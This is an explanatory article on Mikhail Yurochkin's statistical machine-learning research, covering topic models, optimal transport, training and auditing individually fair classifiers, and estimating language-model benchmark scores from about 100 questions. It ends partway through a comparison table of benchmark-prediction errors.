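# Mikhail Yurochkin's research on reliable and trustworthy machine learning

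## Yurochkin's career, his collaborators and the statistical tools they use

Mikhail Yurochkin is a statistician and machine-learning researcher who studies how far people can rely on machine-learning models. Much of his work addresses three problems: training and auditing classifiers so that they treat comparable people similarly, estimating how good a language model is from a small number of test questions, and training a strong model when the only supervision available is weak or flawed. He did much of this work with Yuekai Sun, a statistician at the University of Michigan, and Sun's doctoral students. Yurochkin and Sun approach these seemingly unrelated problems with the same few tools, most of which Yurochkin was using before he worked on any of the three problems.

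Yurochkin did his doctorate in statistics at the University of Michigan under Long Nguyen and defended his thesis, *Geometric Inference in Bayesian Hierarchical Models with Applications to Topic Modeling*, on 16 April 2018. By 2019 he was publishing from the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, where he became a research manager and led the Statistical Large Language Modeling group. The lab still described him as one of its researchers in spring 2025. By November 2025 his homepage listed him as a Staff AI Scientist at the Silicon Valley lab of the Institute of Foundation Models, part of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi. He leads the lab's work on data mixing, which is choosing how much of each kind of text to use in the first and longest stage of a language model's training.

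*K2-Horizon* (November 2026), the institute's report on a family of six open language models, is the newest evidence of that post. It lists Yurochkin as a lead for both pre-training data and mid-training data.

### Latent variables and topic models

Yurochkin's thesis deals with unlabelled structure, and its main subject is the topic model, a statistical model of a collection of documents. In the standard version, latent Dirichlet allocation, a topic is a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary. A topic about war, for example, gives high probability to "army" and "guns". Each document has its own weights over the topics, such as 70% war and 30% sailing. The model generates each word in a document by drawing a topic according to those weights and then drawing a word from that topic.

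The topics and weights are latent variables, unobserved quantities that a statistical model infers from observed ones, in this case the words. Inference looks for the topics and weights under which the actual words would have been likely. This reduces thousands of word counts to perhaps a dozen weights that a person can read. But a latent variable is only as good as the model it belongs to. A topic is whatever list of probabilities fits the counts, and a person still has to look at its top words and decide to call it "war". Yurochkin's later work on benchmarks treats a language model's abilities in much the same way, as hidden quantities inferred from a record of right and wrong answers.

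Yurochkin and Nguyen added a geometric view of topics. If each word's probability is a coordinate, a topic is a point in a space with as many dimensions as the vocabulary has words. A document that mixes three topics lies inside the triangle with those topics at its corners. With more topics, the triangle becomes a simplex, the same kind of shape in more dimensions. Learning the topics means finding the corners of the shape from a noisy cloud of points inside it.

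*Geometric Dirichlet Means Algorithm for topic inference* (Yurochkin and Nguyen, 2016) finds the corners by clustering. The algorithm sorts the documents into as many groups as there are topics, draws a ray from the centre of all the documents through the average of each group, and extends the ray to an estimated corner. This works if the triangle is equilateral or if most documents sit close to a corner. If the triangle is lopsided and documents are spread through the middle, the rays point in the wrong directions.

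Yurochkin, Guha and colleagues (2019) solved the lopsided case in *Dirichlet Simplex Nest and Geometric Inference*. They showed that the covariance of the data, meaning how the coordinates vary together, contains enough information to rescale the triangle until it is equilateral. Clustering after the rescaling gives rays that run through the corners. How far to extend the rays depends only on how the documents spread over the topics, so a quick simulation can determine the distance. On a toy problem with 5,000 points in a lopsided triangle, the new algorithm took under a second and was about as accurate as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a standard simulation method that took ten minutes. The argument assumes that all topics are equally common on average, which is often untrue of real collections of text. Yurochkin and colleagues also extended the model from word counts to continuous data and tried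 it on both text and financial data.

In another 2019 paper with Nguyen, which the lab presented in a question-and-answer post, Yurochkin, Fan and colleagues let the corners move so that the model could follow topics as they change over time (*Using geometry to understand documents*, 2019).

### Optimal transport

Optimal transport is the mathematics of turning one probability distribution into another at the lowest total cost of moving mass. Suppose half the mass is at position 0 and half at position 2, and it has to end up half at 1 and half at 3. Let the cost of moving a unit of mass be the distance it travels. Moving the half at 0 to 1 and the half at 2 to 3 has a total cost of ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1. Moving the half at 0 to 3 and the half at 2 to 1 has a total cost of ½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2. The first plan has the lowest possible cost, so the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions,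 which is defined here as that lowest cost, is 1.

In general, let $p_i$ be the mass at starting point $i$, $q_j$ the mass wanted at destination $j$, and $C_{ij}$ the cost of moving one unit from $i$ to $j$. A transport plan $\Gamma$ states how much mass $\Gamma_{ij}$ travels along each route, and the distance is

$$W_1(p,q)=\min_{\Gamma\ge 0}\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}\Gamma_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_j\Gamma_{ij}=p_i,\;\;\sum_i\Gamma_{ij}=q_j.$$

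The two conditions make sure that all the mass leaves and that the right amount arrives everywhere.

Two features of this definition matter in all of Yurochkin's work with it. First, the Wasserstein distance depends on how far the mass moves, so it is small in the example. A measure based on overlap would rate the two distributions as completely different because they share no position, and would give the same result if the destination were a thousand units away. Second, a researcher has to choose the costs $C_{ij}$. Setting a cost near zero for moving between two people who differ only in race or sex builds a view of fairness into the distance, and Yurochkin and Sun use transport this way in their work on classifiers.

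Yurochkin first published work using transport in 2017, in a paper on clustering grouped data whose first author was Nhat Ho. The clearest early example is about comparing documents. An existing method, the word mover's distance, represents each word as a point in space and places words that tend to occur together near each other. It then measures how far the words of one document would have to travel to become the words of the other. The method recognizes that "ship" and "boat" are close, but it is slow because the computing time grows faster than the cube of the number of distinct words.

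In *Hierarchical Optimal Transport for Document Representation*, Yurochkin, Claici and colleagues (2019) used a topic model to split the comparison of documents into two transport problems, one between topics and one between documents. They fitted 70 topics to a collection, kept the 20 highest-weighted words of each, and computed the word mover's distance between every pair of topics. These steps are needed only once per collection. They then treated each document as a distribution over topics and transported topic weights from one document to the other, using the stored topic distances as costs. This second problem is very small regardless of document length.

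On 3,037 Project Gutenberg books, which average 4,367 distinct words but only about 13 major topics, the word mover's distance compared 0.3 pairs of books per second and the new method compared 1,720. At those rates, comparing every pair would take about six months with the word mover's distance and 45 minutes with the new method. The speed advantage depends on text length, and the new method was slower on tweets, which average fewer than ten distinct words. *A Survey on Optimal Transport for Machine Learning* (2021) reviews the classification experiments and reports that no method was the most accurate on every collection, though the new method had the lowest average error relative to a plain word-count baseline.

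The transport plan also helps a reader see why two books are as far apart as they are, because it shows how much weight moves from each topic of one book to each topic of the other. Yurochkin and his co-authors show the plan for a novel about steamship warfare, with heavily weighted topics they label sailing, war and "elemental", and a lecture by Thomas Huxley, whose topics include geography and plants and animals. A plan that links thousands of individual words is much harder to understand.

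### Estimates, uncertainty and distribution shift

Suppose a language model answers 80 out of 100 randomly chosen questions correctly. The point estimate of its accuracy is 80%, but this doesn't show how much the result could vary by chance. A confidence interval adds a range. Here the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, so the usual 95% interval runs from roughly 72% to 88%. Over many repeated samples, about 95% of intervals built this way would contain the true accuracy.

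A hypothesis test answers a yes-or-no question about the same kind of data. Suppose a second model gets 76 right on a different random hundred. If the two models were equally accurate, a gap of four points or more would still appear in about half of such comparisons, so the result is poor evidence that the first model is better. A fairness audit can similarly test whether a measured disparity is larger than chance would produce in a fair model. Without such a test, a company or regulator may act on a difference that is due to chance.

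Both tools assume that the sample resembles the cases people care about. This assumption fails under distribution shift, when people apply a method to data or models that differ from those they fitted it on. Sun gives the example of polygenic risk scores, which estimate disease risk from many genetic variants. The scores are many times less accurate for people without European ancestry because most subjects in the underlying studies were European. More data of the same kind would narrow the confidence interval without correcting the error.

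Yurochkin now works on data mixing, which is partly a way of managing this problem. *One-shot/static data mixing*, one of Sun's lectures, treats it as an optimisation over the share of each data source, with the aim of training a model that does well on every measure of loss. In one of its examples, an image classifier is trained on photographs from different regions of the world and tested for accuracy on each region. If one region dominates the mixture, the classifier will perform badly on the others.

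Training a full-size language model on every candidate data mixture is too expensive. For *K2-Horizon*, the team compared three mixtures, including one heavy in web text and one heavy in instruction-style data. For each mixture, they trained a grid of 33 small models of at most 1.5 billion parameters, fitted curves for how the loss falls with model size and training data, and extended the curves to the sizes they planned to build. They then used a second regression to turn the predicted losses into predicted scores on 13 benchmarks. In actual runs at 1.5 billion parameters, the instruction-heavy mixture averaged 40.5 and the web-heavy one 36.6. But at 31.2 billion parameters, the predicted scores were 57.4 for the web-heavy mixture and 55.1 for the instruction-heavy one, and the team chose the web-heavy mixture.

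That was a bold judgement, because the targets were about 20 times the largest model size in the fit and about 340 times the largest amount of training data. The predicted averages have no confidence intervals, and a gap of 2.3 points could be well within the error of such a long extrapolation. The web-heavy mixture came first at all three sizes for which the team made predictions, and at the largest it led on 11 of the 13 benchmarks. This consistency favours the method, but the same fitted procedure produced all of those predictions, so they do not independently confirm one another.

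### The collaboration with Yuekai Sun

Sun joined Michigan's statistics department in 2016, while Yurochkin was a doctoral student there. Their first joint paper was the 2019 paper on lopsided simplices, with Yurochkin and Aritra Guha as equal first authors, Sun third and Nguyen last. In his *Curriculum Vitae*, Sun lists 29 conference papers with Yurochkin from 2019 to 2025. Most from 2020 to 2022 dealt with fairness and distribution shift, and from 2023 the pair moved to language models. Alongside his Michigan post, Sun has been a researcher at MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models since 2025. He lists *K2-V2* (2025), the report on the institute's previous open model, among his publications, and he is listed on the same K2-Horizon data teams as Yurochkin.

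In machine learning, the first author of a paper has usually done most of the work, and the last is usually the senior researcher who directed it. Sun is last on most of the fairness papers. Yurochkin is first on the two main papers about training fair classifiers, and he and Sun wrote the second by themselves. Sun's students Songkai Xue and Subha Maity are first on the papers about auditing and statistical inference.

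Yurochkin moves to last author in his work on language models. He holds that position on tinyBenchmarks, the 2024 paper on estimating benchmark scores from about 100 questions, on its follow-up about testing a model with many differently worded prompts, and on papers about routing questions to the most suitable model. Felipe Maia Polo, the first author of tinyBenchmarks and its follow-up, was Sun's doctoral student, so even this line of work, which looks most like Yurochkin's own, drew on Sun's group.

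The pair's work on weak-to-strong generalization, by contrast, seems to be Sun's project, with Yurochkin as a contributor. In weak-to-strong generalization, a more capable model is trained on a less capable one's supervision so that it ends up better than its supervisor. Another of Sun's students, Seamus Somerstep, is first author of the pair's first paper on the subject, Yurochkin is fifth of six, and Sun is last. Sun also held a $102,000 OpenAI Superalignment Fast Grant, from July 2024 to June 2025, to develop a mathematical theory of it. Author order is only a rough guide, though, and the two men's own lists give the middle authors of one 2024 paper in different orders.

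### Stated motives

Sun writes that AI systems remain prone to unexpected behaviour and are potentially dangerous in the hands of malicious actors. He says his group develops methods for alignment and evaluation to "help us anticipate and manage AI risks", and he lists tinyBenchmarks and the first weak-to-strong paper as part of this work. He presents fairness as a related problem, arguing that distribution shifts often cause algorithmic bias and that statistics can therefore help address it.

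On his homepage, Yurochkin lists his interests as training, data quality, reasoning, evaluation, routing and efficient inference, and says he enjoys finding statistical approaches to them. In *1000s of Customized LLMs*, a set of talk slides from his time at the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, he says today's capable AI still lacks evaluation and efficiency. When IBM Research profiled him in early 2025, the lab summed up his aim as making AI more inclusive, accessible and relevant to everyday life.

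Yurochkin has made no known public statement on AI risk, so his opinion of it is unknown, and it would be a mistake to assume he shares Sun's reasons for their joint papers. Sun lists one of these papers under AI safety, while Yurochkin describes it in his slides as a hundredfold cut in the cost of running benchmarks.

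## Training and auditing classifiers for individual fairness

Individual fairness is the requirement that a model treat comparable people similarly. Cynthia Dwork and four colleagues gave it a mathematical form in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011). Take a model $h$ that turns a description of a person, $x$, into an output such as a score. The model is individually fair if, for every two people,

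$$d_y(h(x_1),h(x_2))\le L\,d_x(x_1,x_2).$$

Here $d_y$ measures how different the outputs are, $d_x$ measures how different the people are for the task at hand, and the constant $L$ limits how fast outputs can change as people become less alike. Researchers call $d_x$ the fair metric. If two résumés differ only in the applicant's name, a sensible fair metric sets the distance between them to zero, so the model must give them the same score.

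Most work on fair machine learning uses group fairness, which compares averages across groups. One version, statistical parity, requires a model to select the same share of each group. A company could meet this requirement by interviewing the best-qualified fifth of its male applicants and a random fifth of its female applicants. A highly qualified woman who was passed over would have good reason to complain. Dwork and her colleagues gave several such examples, in which parity holds but the outcome is blatantly unfair to an individual.

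Dwork and her colleagues also showed that individual fairness brings parity exactly when the two groups are close in earthmover (Wasserstein) distance, with the fair metric as the cost. If the groups differ in ways that are relevant under the metric, an individually fair model may select them at different rates. They wanted both kinds of fairness where possible, as *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024) points out, and proposed using sensitive information and randomness to achieve them.

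### How SenSR trains a classifier

Practitioners long dismissed individual fairness as impractical because most tasks have no accepted fair metric and a condition on every possible pair of people is hard to check or enforce. Yurochkin, Bower and Sun addressed both problems with a method called SenSR in *Training Individually Fair ML Models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness* (2019).

The method needs a list of sensitive directions, meaning directions in the data along which people differ because of race, sex or something else that shouldn't matter. The squared fair metric is

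$$d_x(x_1,x_2)^2=(x_1-x_2)^\top\Sigma\,(x_1-x_2),$$

where the matrix $\Sigma$ deletes any difference along the sensitive directions and leaves other differences alone. Deleting the race and sex columns from the data would not be enough, because other columns carry some of the same information. For income prediction, Yurochkin and his co-authors therefore trained a simple classifier to guess sex from the remaining features, and added the direction it relied on to the list.

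The squared fair metric then becomes the transport cost in a Wasserstein distance. This cost is zero for moving a person along a sensitive direction, positive for moving them in any other direction, and infinite for changing their correct label. Two populations are close under this distance if they consist of comparable people with the same labels.

With this distance, an auditor can automate a well-known kind of experiment. In a correspondence study, investigators change the names on a stack of résumés and see whether employers respond differently. The SenSR auditor searches over all populations within a small budget $\epsilon$ of the real data $P_n$ for the one on which the model does worst:

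$$\max_{P:\,W(P,P_n)\le\epsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(h(x),y)\big].$$

The loss $\ell$ measures how wrong the model is about a person with features $x$ and correct label $y$.

Suppose each person has a sensitive coordinate $a$, which is 0 for one group and −1 for the other, and a relevant coordinate $b$. A classifier computes the score $2a+b$, with higher scores favouring the positive label. A person at (0, 1) whose correct label is positive has a score of 1 and a logistic loss of $\log(1+e^{-1})=0.31$. The comparable person at (−1, 1) has a score of −1 and a loss of 1.31. Differences in $a$ don't count towards the distance between people, so the auditor finds this gap even with a budget of zero.

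A classifier that gives $a$ no weight has a loss of 0.31 at both points. The auditor can raise the loss only by changing $b$, which uses up budget. With a budget of 0.01, the auditor can lower $b$ from 1 to 0.9, which raises the loss only to 0.34.

A search over all nearby populations sounds hopeless, but a known duality result reduces it to a problem with one unknown number, $\lambda$:

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\Big\{\lambda\epsilon+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_x\big[\ell(h(x),y_i)-\lambda\,d_x(x,x_i)^2\big]\Big\}.$$

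The number $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of fair distance. Once it is fixed, the auditor can search separately for each person, looking for a comparable person on whom the loss is high enough to outweigh the penalty for the distance between them.

SenSR trains a classifier by alternating this attack with ordinary learning. At each step, it draws a small batch of examples and changes each one to increase the classifier's loss, minus a penalty for the distance moved. It raises the penalty if the average distance exceeds a set limit and lowers it if the average falls short. It then updates the classifier to do better on the changed examples, keeping their original labels. Engineers use nearly the same loop to protect image classifiers against tiny malicious changes to pixels, but SenSR permits large changes as long as they are along sensitive directions.

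This version of fairness is weaker than Dwork's because it averages over a population, while her condition covers every pair of people. If a free change raises the loss by 1 for one person in a thousand, the average rises by only 0.001. Yurochkin and colleagues state that their search can detect only aggregate violations, so a model can pass the audit while treating a few people very badly.

### Experiments on sentiment and income

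The first experiment used a classifier that labels words as positive or negative. It represented each word as a list of 300 numbers learned from how people use words in text. Trained normally, it was 95% accurate, but when given people's names, it tended to rate typically white names as positive and typically African-American names as negative. The sensitive directions came from a list of about 11,000 New York City baby names, which included only 32 of the 94 test names.

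With SenSR, accuracy was 94%. The gap in average score between white and African-American names fell from 7.01 to 0.30, and the gap between male and female names fell from 5.59 to 0.19. Yurochkin and colleagues also compared "Let's go get Italian food" with the same sentence about Mexican food, a difference that no name list covers directly. The gap between those two sentences' scores fell from 4.10 to 0.23.

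They then used the 94 test names as the sensitive directions. The race gap shrank further, to 0.11. But the food gap was 1.11, nearly five times as large as with the baby names, so a metric that fits a short list of cases too closely can fail on others.

In the second experiment, classifiers predicted whether each of about 45,000 people in a US dataset called Adult earned at least $50,000 a year. Consistency is how often the prediction stayed the same across copies of a person's record that differed only in the sensitive entries. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on high and low earners.

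| Method | Balanced accuracy | Same prediction for husband and wife | Same prediction across sex and race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 82.9% | 84.8% | 86.5% |
| Deleting sensitive directions first | 82.7% | 86.8% | 100% |
| Adversarial debiasing (a group method) | 81.5% | 80.7% | 84.1% |
| SenSR | 78.9% | 93.4% | 98.4% |

The husband-and-wife column is the most informative because the list of sensitive directions did not directly include marital role. Deleting the sensitive directions hardly improved the result in that column. Adversarial debiasing cut the gap in correct predictions between the sexes by more than half, but it produced a less consistent model than ordinary training did.

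SenSR improved fairness but lowered balanced accuracy by four points, and it gives users little control over this trade-off. *SENSEI* (Yurochkin and Sun, 2020) replaced the worst-case loss with a separate penalty on differences between the model's outputs for comparable inputs. Users can trade accuracy against fairness by adjusting the penalty's weight.

### A statistical test for unfairness

*Statistical inference for individual fairness* (Maity, Xue and colleagues, 2021) turned the SenSR attack into a hypothesis test. An earlier test by Xue, Yurochkin and Sun worked only when the features could take finitely many values.

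The auditor takes a sample of people whose data was not used to train the model and changes each person's data in a fixed number of small steps meant to increase the penalized loss. The statistic is defined by this fixed procedure rather than by the true worst case because, for a neural network, nobody can be sure of finding the worst case, and the result would depend on the search method. This definition makes the statistic reproducible and makes it possible to work out how it varies by chance.

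For each person, the auditor divides the loss after the move by the loss before it. In the example above, the ratio is 1.31/0.31, or about 4.2. If the $n$ ratios have mean $S_n$ and standard deviation $V_n$, the test statistic at the 5% level is

$$T_n=S_n-\frac{1.645}{\sqrt n}V_n,$$

and the auditor rejects the hypothesis that the model is fair if $T_n$ exceeds 1.25. Suppose the mean ratio is 1.40 and the standard deviation 1.2. With 100 people, $T_n$ is 1.20 and the auditor can't reject. With 400 people it is 1.30 and the auditor can.

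The threshold of 1.25 is the reciprocal of four-fifths, a ratio taken from a US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission guideline. Under the guideline, the selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's rate. The test compares individuals' losses rather than groups' selection rates, so a rejection isn't evidence of a breach of the guideline. Maity and colleagues treat 1.25 as a general starting point that an auditor can change.

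If the test rejects a model, the model's average loss ratio across the population is probably above 1.25 under the chosen metric and attack. In large samples, the test wrongly rejects a model below that threshold at most 5% of the time. A rejection doesn't identify any particular person as a victim of unfair treatment.

Failing to reject the hypothesis that a model is fair is much weaker evidence than rejecting it, because the sample may have been too small or the attack may have stopped too early to find the problem. The 5% guarantee protects the owner of a fair model from a false accusation, but the public has no matching protection against an unfair model that passes. The authors recommend running the attack for as long as the computing budget allows. The attack also needs the model's gradients, which show how its loss responds to small changes in the input, so the test mostly suits a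 company's own investigators.

On the Adult data, over ten repetitions, the test rejected the ordinary model every time, with an average statistic of 3.68. It never rejected SenSR, whose average was 1.02. Reductions, a group-fairness method, brought the difference in error rates between the sexes from −0.151 to 0.001, but its statistic was 5.71, worse than the ordinary model's. Maity and colleagues conjecture that such methods balance outcomes by treating similar people in different groups differently. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, however, Reductions slightly improved individual fairness, though the test still rejected it every time.

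The auditor built the fair metric for Adult by the same method used to train SenSR, although from separate data. SenSR's perfect record on Adult is therefore good evidence that it achieves the kind of fairness it was trained for, but weak evidence that it would satisfy an auditor who defined comparable people differently.

### Who chooses the fair metric?

The main objection to this line of work is that every result above depends on a metric, and someone has to decide which differences between people it excludes. Dwork and her colleagues left the choice to regulators or civil rights organisations, but those bodies have not produced widely accepted metrics for most tasks.

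One option is to learn the metric from examples. In *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data*, Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020) assume that people agree more than they disagree about what is fair, so a metric can at least capture the cases they agree on. Their first method, FACE, takes groups of comparable examples, such as a list of first names, finds the directions in which members of a group differ most, and treats those directions as sensitive. Their second, EXPLORE, takes pairs that people have marked as comparable or not, and fits a metric under which the comparable pairs are close.

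FACE learns more from clean data than EXPLORE does, but it makes errors if the people in a group also differ in relevant ways. Let $r$ be the ratio of the weakest sensitive variation in the group to the strongest variation of any other kind. The bound on the error in the metric includes a term $1/(r-1)$, which more data of the same kind does not reduce. This term is 0.1 when $r$ is 11 but rises to 1 when $r$ is 2. Because the error can never exceed 1, the bound then guarantees nothing. EXPLORE works better with mixed or noisy comparisons.

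Mukherjee and colleagues tried both methods on seven known prejudicial associations in word representations, such as the link between European-American names and pleasant words. Each method weakened five of the seven until they were no longer statistically significant, and both kept harmless associations, such as the one between flowers and pleasantness. Two earlier debiasing methods left all seven significant.

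On the Adult data, EXPLORE combined with SenSR raised husband-and-wife consistency from 93.4% to 96.6% and slightly improved accuracy. But the paper defines a comparable pair as a man and a woman in the same income class. Income is what the model predicts, and if women earn less for the same work, this definition builds the pay gap into the metric.

Learning the metric therefore moves the choice earlier, to when someone decides which examples are comparable. I think this is progress only where the examples are easy to judge.

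A civil rights organisation would find it much easier to say that a first name should not affect a screening score than to write down a matrix. Other people can also check and dispute a list of names.

The other reply is that a slightly wrong metric does limited harm. SenSR's guarantee says that if some available classifier is both accurate and fair, then training will find one whose loss an auditor can't raise by much. The error in that guarantee includes the term

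$$\frac{K\,\delta_c\,D^2}{\sqrt\epsilon},$$

where $\delta_c$ measures the gap between the metric in use and the exact one, $K$ is how steeply the loss can change, and $D$ is the width of the data. The other error terms shrink as the training set grows. This one shrinks only if the metric improves, and cutting the budget $\epsilon$ by a factor of 100 makes it ten times larger. The term also presupposes that an exact metric exists. If two communities disagree about which differences are relevant, the guarantee can't settle which of them is right.

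The test has a similar weakness. In a simulation, Maity and colleagues rotated the direction that the metric ignores, first by 5 degrees and then by 10, and the test began to reject some classifiers that were fair under the true metric. Their bound on the harm from a wrong metric grows exponentially with the length of the attack, so following their advice to run long attacks weakens this guarantee, although the actual harm may be far below the bound.

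Researchers are still working out how to learn a fairness metric from people. Hanchen Wang and colleagues used absolute ratings in *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (2019) because they are easier to obtain, even though people find relative judgements easier to make. *FairExpand* (2025) deals with networks of people for which only some similarity information is available.

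Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, still describe the missing metric as the main obstacle to wide adoption. Their method asks experts whether person $i$ is more similar to person $j$ or person $k$, and allows for mistaken answers. They trained classifiers with SenSeI using the recovered metrics, and measured fairness with the loss ratio from the 2021 test. On every dataset they reported in detail, the ratio under the recovered metric was within 1% of the ratio under the true one. But the true metrics were random matrices, and a computer simulated the experts' answers. The experiments show that the method can recover a metric if people's answers follow one, but they don't test whether real experts' answers do.

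### Outliers, distribution shift and language models

SenSR and the test both rely on transport distances, which are known to be sensitive to outliers. All the mass has to move, so one corrupted record can dominate the total. If 99 of 100 points are already in place and the last is 100 units away, the average squared cost is 100. Mukherjee, Guha and colleagues (2020), in *Outlier-Robust Optimal Transport*, proved that capping the cost of each move is equivalent to allowing suspicious mass to be discarded at a penalty. With a cap of 1, the cost in the example falls to 0.01. In a test on handwritten digits, where 2,000 of 10,000 images were of digits absent from a clean reference set, their method correctly classified 89.7% of images as normal or outlying, compared with 81.9% for the best competing method. They tested the method on estimating averages and detecting outliers, and its value for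 fair training remains to be shown.

Enforcing individual fairness can also help a model under distribution shift. In *Domain Adaptation meets Individual Fairness. And they get along*, Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues (2022) proved that it can keep a model accurate on a new population, provided that the true relation between features and labels is itself fair under the metric. In a task of predicting occupations from biographies, they measured accuracy for the sex that the model classified less accurately in each occupation. Both SenSR and SenSeI raised the average of this accuracy over occupations from 77.9% to 80.2%. Conversely, methods that make two populations look alike to a model can enforce individual fairness if the populations are, say, men and women. The proof of this assumes that people's relevant attributes are independent of their sex, which is often false in data shaped by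 past discrimination. In the experiments, these methods made predictions less consistent than SenSeI did, but they needed only data split into the two groups, not a fair metric.

Without correction, the biography classifiers, which used features from a pre-trained language model, could switch a prediction from attorney to paralegal when only the name and pronouns changed. *Metric-Fair Prompting* (2025) applies individual fairness to language models more directly, by writing the fairness metric into the prompt as a constraint on the model's answers. This takes far less computation than retraining and needs no access to the model's internals. But it leaves the model's weights unchanged, so SenSR's guarantee does not cover it, and an outside auditor without access to gradients could not check the result with the 2021 test.

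## Estimating a language model's benchmark score from 100 questions

The classifiers in the fairness experiments are small, so an auditor can run them on every available record with very little computation. By contrast, testing a large language model once on HELM, a collection of benchmarks from Stanford, takes over 4,000 GPU hours or, for a commercial model, over $10,000 in fees. Developers also repeat such tests many times while they train a model or adjust its prompts.

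Researchers can save money by estimating a model's score on a whole benchmark from its answers to a small part of it, which they call benchmark prediction. The simplest method is to ask 100 random questions. If the true score is 80%, the estimate misses it by about 3.2 percentage points on average. In *tinyBenchmarks*, Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) cut the average error to about 2 points by using the records of models that had already taken the whole test.

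### The model behind tinyBenchmarks

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of models from educational testing that predicts whether a test-taker will answer an item correctly from the taker's abilities and the item's properties. Psychometricians use it for exams such as the SAT and GRE. Maia Polo and colleagues treat language models as the test-takers. The probability that model $l$ answers question $i$ correctly is

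$$p_{il}=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-\alpha_i^\top\theta_l+\beta_i)}.$$

Here $\theta_l$ is a vector of the model's abilities, $\alpha_i$ is how much the question depends on each ability, and $\beta_i$ is the question's difficulty. The researchers infer these three latent variables from a table of right and wrong answers.

Suppose there is only one ability, and a question has $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=1$. A model with ability 0 answers it correctly 27% of the time, and a model with ability 1 does 73% of the time. For an easier question with $\beta=-1$, the figures are 73% and 95%. A right answer to the harder question is therefore better evidence of high ability. In practice, the researchers tried 2, 5, 10 and 15 abilities and kept the number that best predicted held-out answers.

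A clustering algorithm then sorts the benchmark's questions into 100 groups with similar values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and the researchers keep the question nearest the centre of each group. Each chosen question's weight is its group's share of the benchmark. MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, has about 14,000 questions, so a question representing a group of 280 counts for 2% of the score.

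A more direct method is to group questions that the same past models got right. But some of those patterns are coincidences, and the patterns can change as new kinds of model appear. IRT reduces each question to at most 16 numbers, which makes it less likely to capture coincidences.

### Filling in the unasked questions

The weighted score uses only the 100 observed answers. The p-IRT estimate ("performance IRT") also fills in the other 13,900. Keeping the question parameters fixed, the researchers find the abilities that make the new model's 100 answers most likely. They then compute its probability of answering each unasked question correctly and average everything:

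$$\hat Z_{\text{p-IRT}}=\frac1N\Big(\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{asked}}Y_i+\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{unasked}}\hat p_i\Big),$$

where $N$ is the number of questions in the benchmark and $Y_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

On MMLU, less than 1% of this total comes from actual answers. The estimate has little random error, especially if the abilities are fitted on answers from several benchmarks at once. But if the IRT formula describes the new model poorly, the estimate will be biased, and asking more questions may not remove the bias.

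The weighted score has the opposite weakness, with little bias but a lot of chance variation. The final estimate, gp-IRT ("generalized p-IRT"), mixes the two:

$$\hat Z_{\text{gp-IRT}}=\lambda\,\hat Z_{\text{observed}}+(1-\lambda)\,\hat Z_{\text{p-IRT}},\qquad \lambda=\frac{b^2}{v+b^2}.$$

Here $v$ is the variance of the observed score and $b$ is the bias of the p-IRT estimate. If the observed score is unbiased and the p-IRT estimate has no variance, the mixture's expected squared error is $\lambda^2v+(1-\lambda)^2b^2$, which this choice of $\lambda$ minimizes.

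If $b$ is 0.02 and $v$ is 0.0005, the weight on the observed score is 0.0004/0.0009, or 0.44. An observed score of 0.70 and a p-IRT estimate of 0.66 combine to 0.678. With four times as many questions, $v$ would fall to 0.000125 and the weight on the observed score would rise to 0.76.

Both inputs are approximations. For $v$, the researchers divide the variance a random sample would have by 4, assuming that well-chosen questions halve the standard deviation. For $b$, they fit the IRT model on half of the past models and measure how far off its predictions are for the other half. The bias estimate therefore applies to models that resemble the past ones.

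### Results on 395 models

Maia Polo and colleagues collected the results of 395 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that combined MMLU with five other tests, about 29,000 questions in all. They fitted the method on three quarters of the models and tested it on the rest, which were chosen at random in one version of the experiment and were the most recent models in the other.

With 100 questions per test, the best methods had an average error of about 2 points under both splits. On MMLU, that is 140 times fewer questions than the full test. Thirty questions from each of the six tests were enough to estimate the Leaderboard's overall average. In the random split on MMLU, individual errors were at most 4 points for all but one or so of the 99 test models. The exception had an extremely low score.

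The researchers found similar accuracy on HELM, with only 30 models, and on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 judges the answers. Combining the p-IRT estimate with the observed score was at least as accurate as using the observed score alone every time, and took only a few seconds to compute.

They also tested 40 models specialized in fields such as code, biology and finance. A biology model may do well on MMLU's biology questions and poorly elsewhere, so a method fitted on general models could misestimate its overall score. Estimates from questions chosen by past models' right and wrong answers were clearly less accurate for this group, while estimates from questions chosen by IRT parameters were only slightly affected.

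An estimate with an average error of 2 points is accurate enough to tell a strong model from a mediocre one or to follow a model's progress through training, but not to reliably rank two models that are a point apart. The researchers released the 100-question versions as datasets, and Yurochkin and his co-authors later used them to score weak-to-strong experiments.

### What happens with stronger models

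In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, using results from more than 80 models on each. They first split the models at random, as in the easier tinyBenchmarks test. With 50 questions, the average of a random sample missed the true score by 4.8 points, and gp-IRT missed it by 3.3.

A very simple method did better than gp-IRT and most of the other methods. It selects questions at random, then uses past models' results to fit a regression that predicts the full score from the answers to those questions. Its average error was 2.9 points, and searching through 10,000 random samples for the best one reduced this only to 2.7. Zhang and colleagues conclude that choosing questions carefully matters much less than learning how the sampled answers relate to the full score.

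They then fitted each method on the weakest half of the models and tested it on the strongest 30%. The table gives the average errors with 100 questions, in percentage points.

| Method | Similar models | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of a random sample | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| Random sample plus regression | 2.1 | 12.1 |
| p-IRT | 2.1 | 3.7 |
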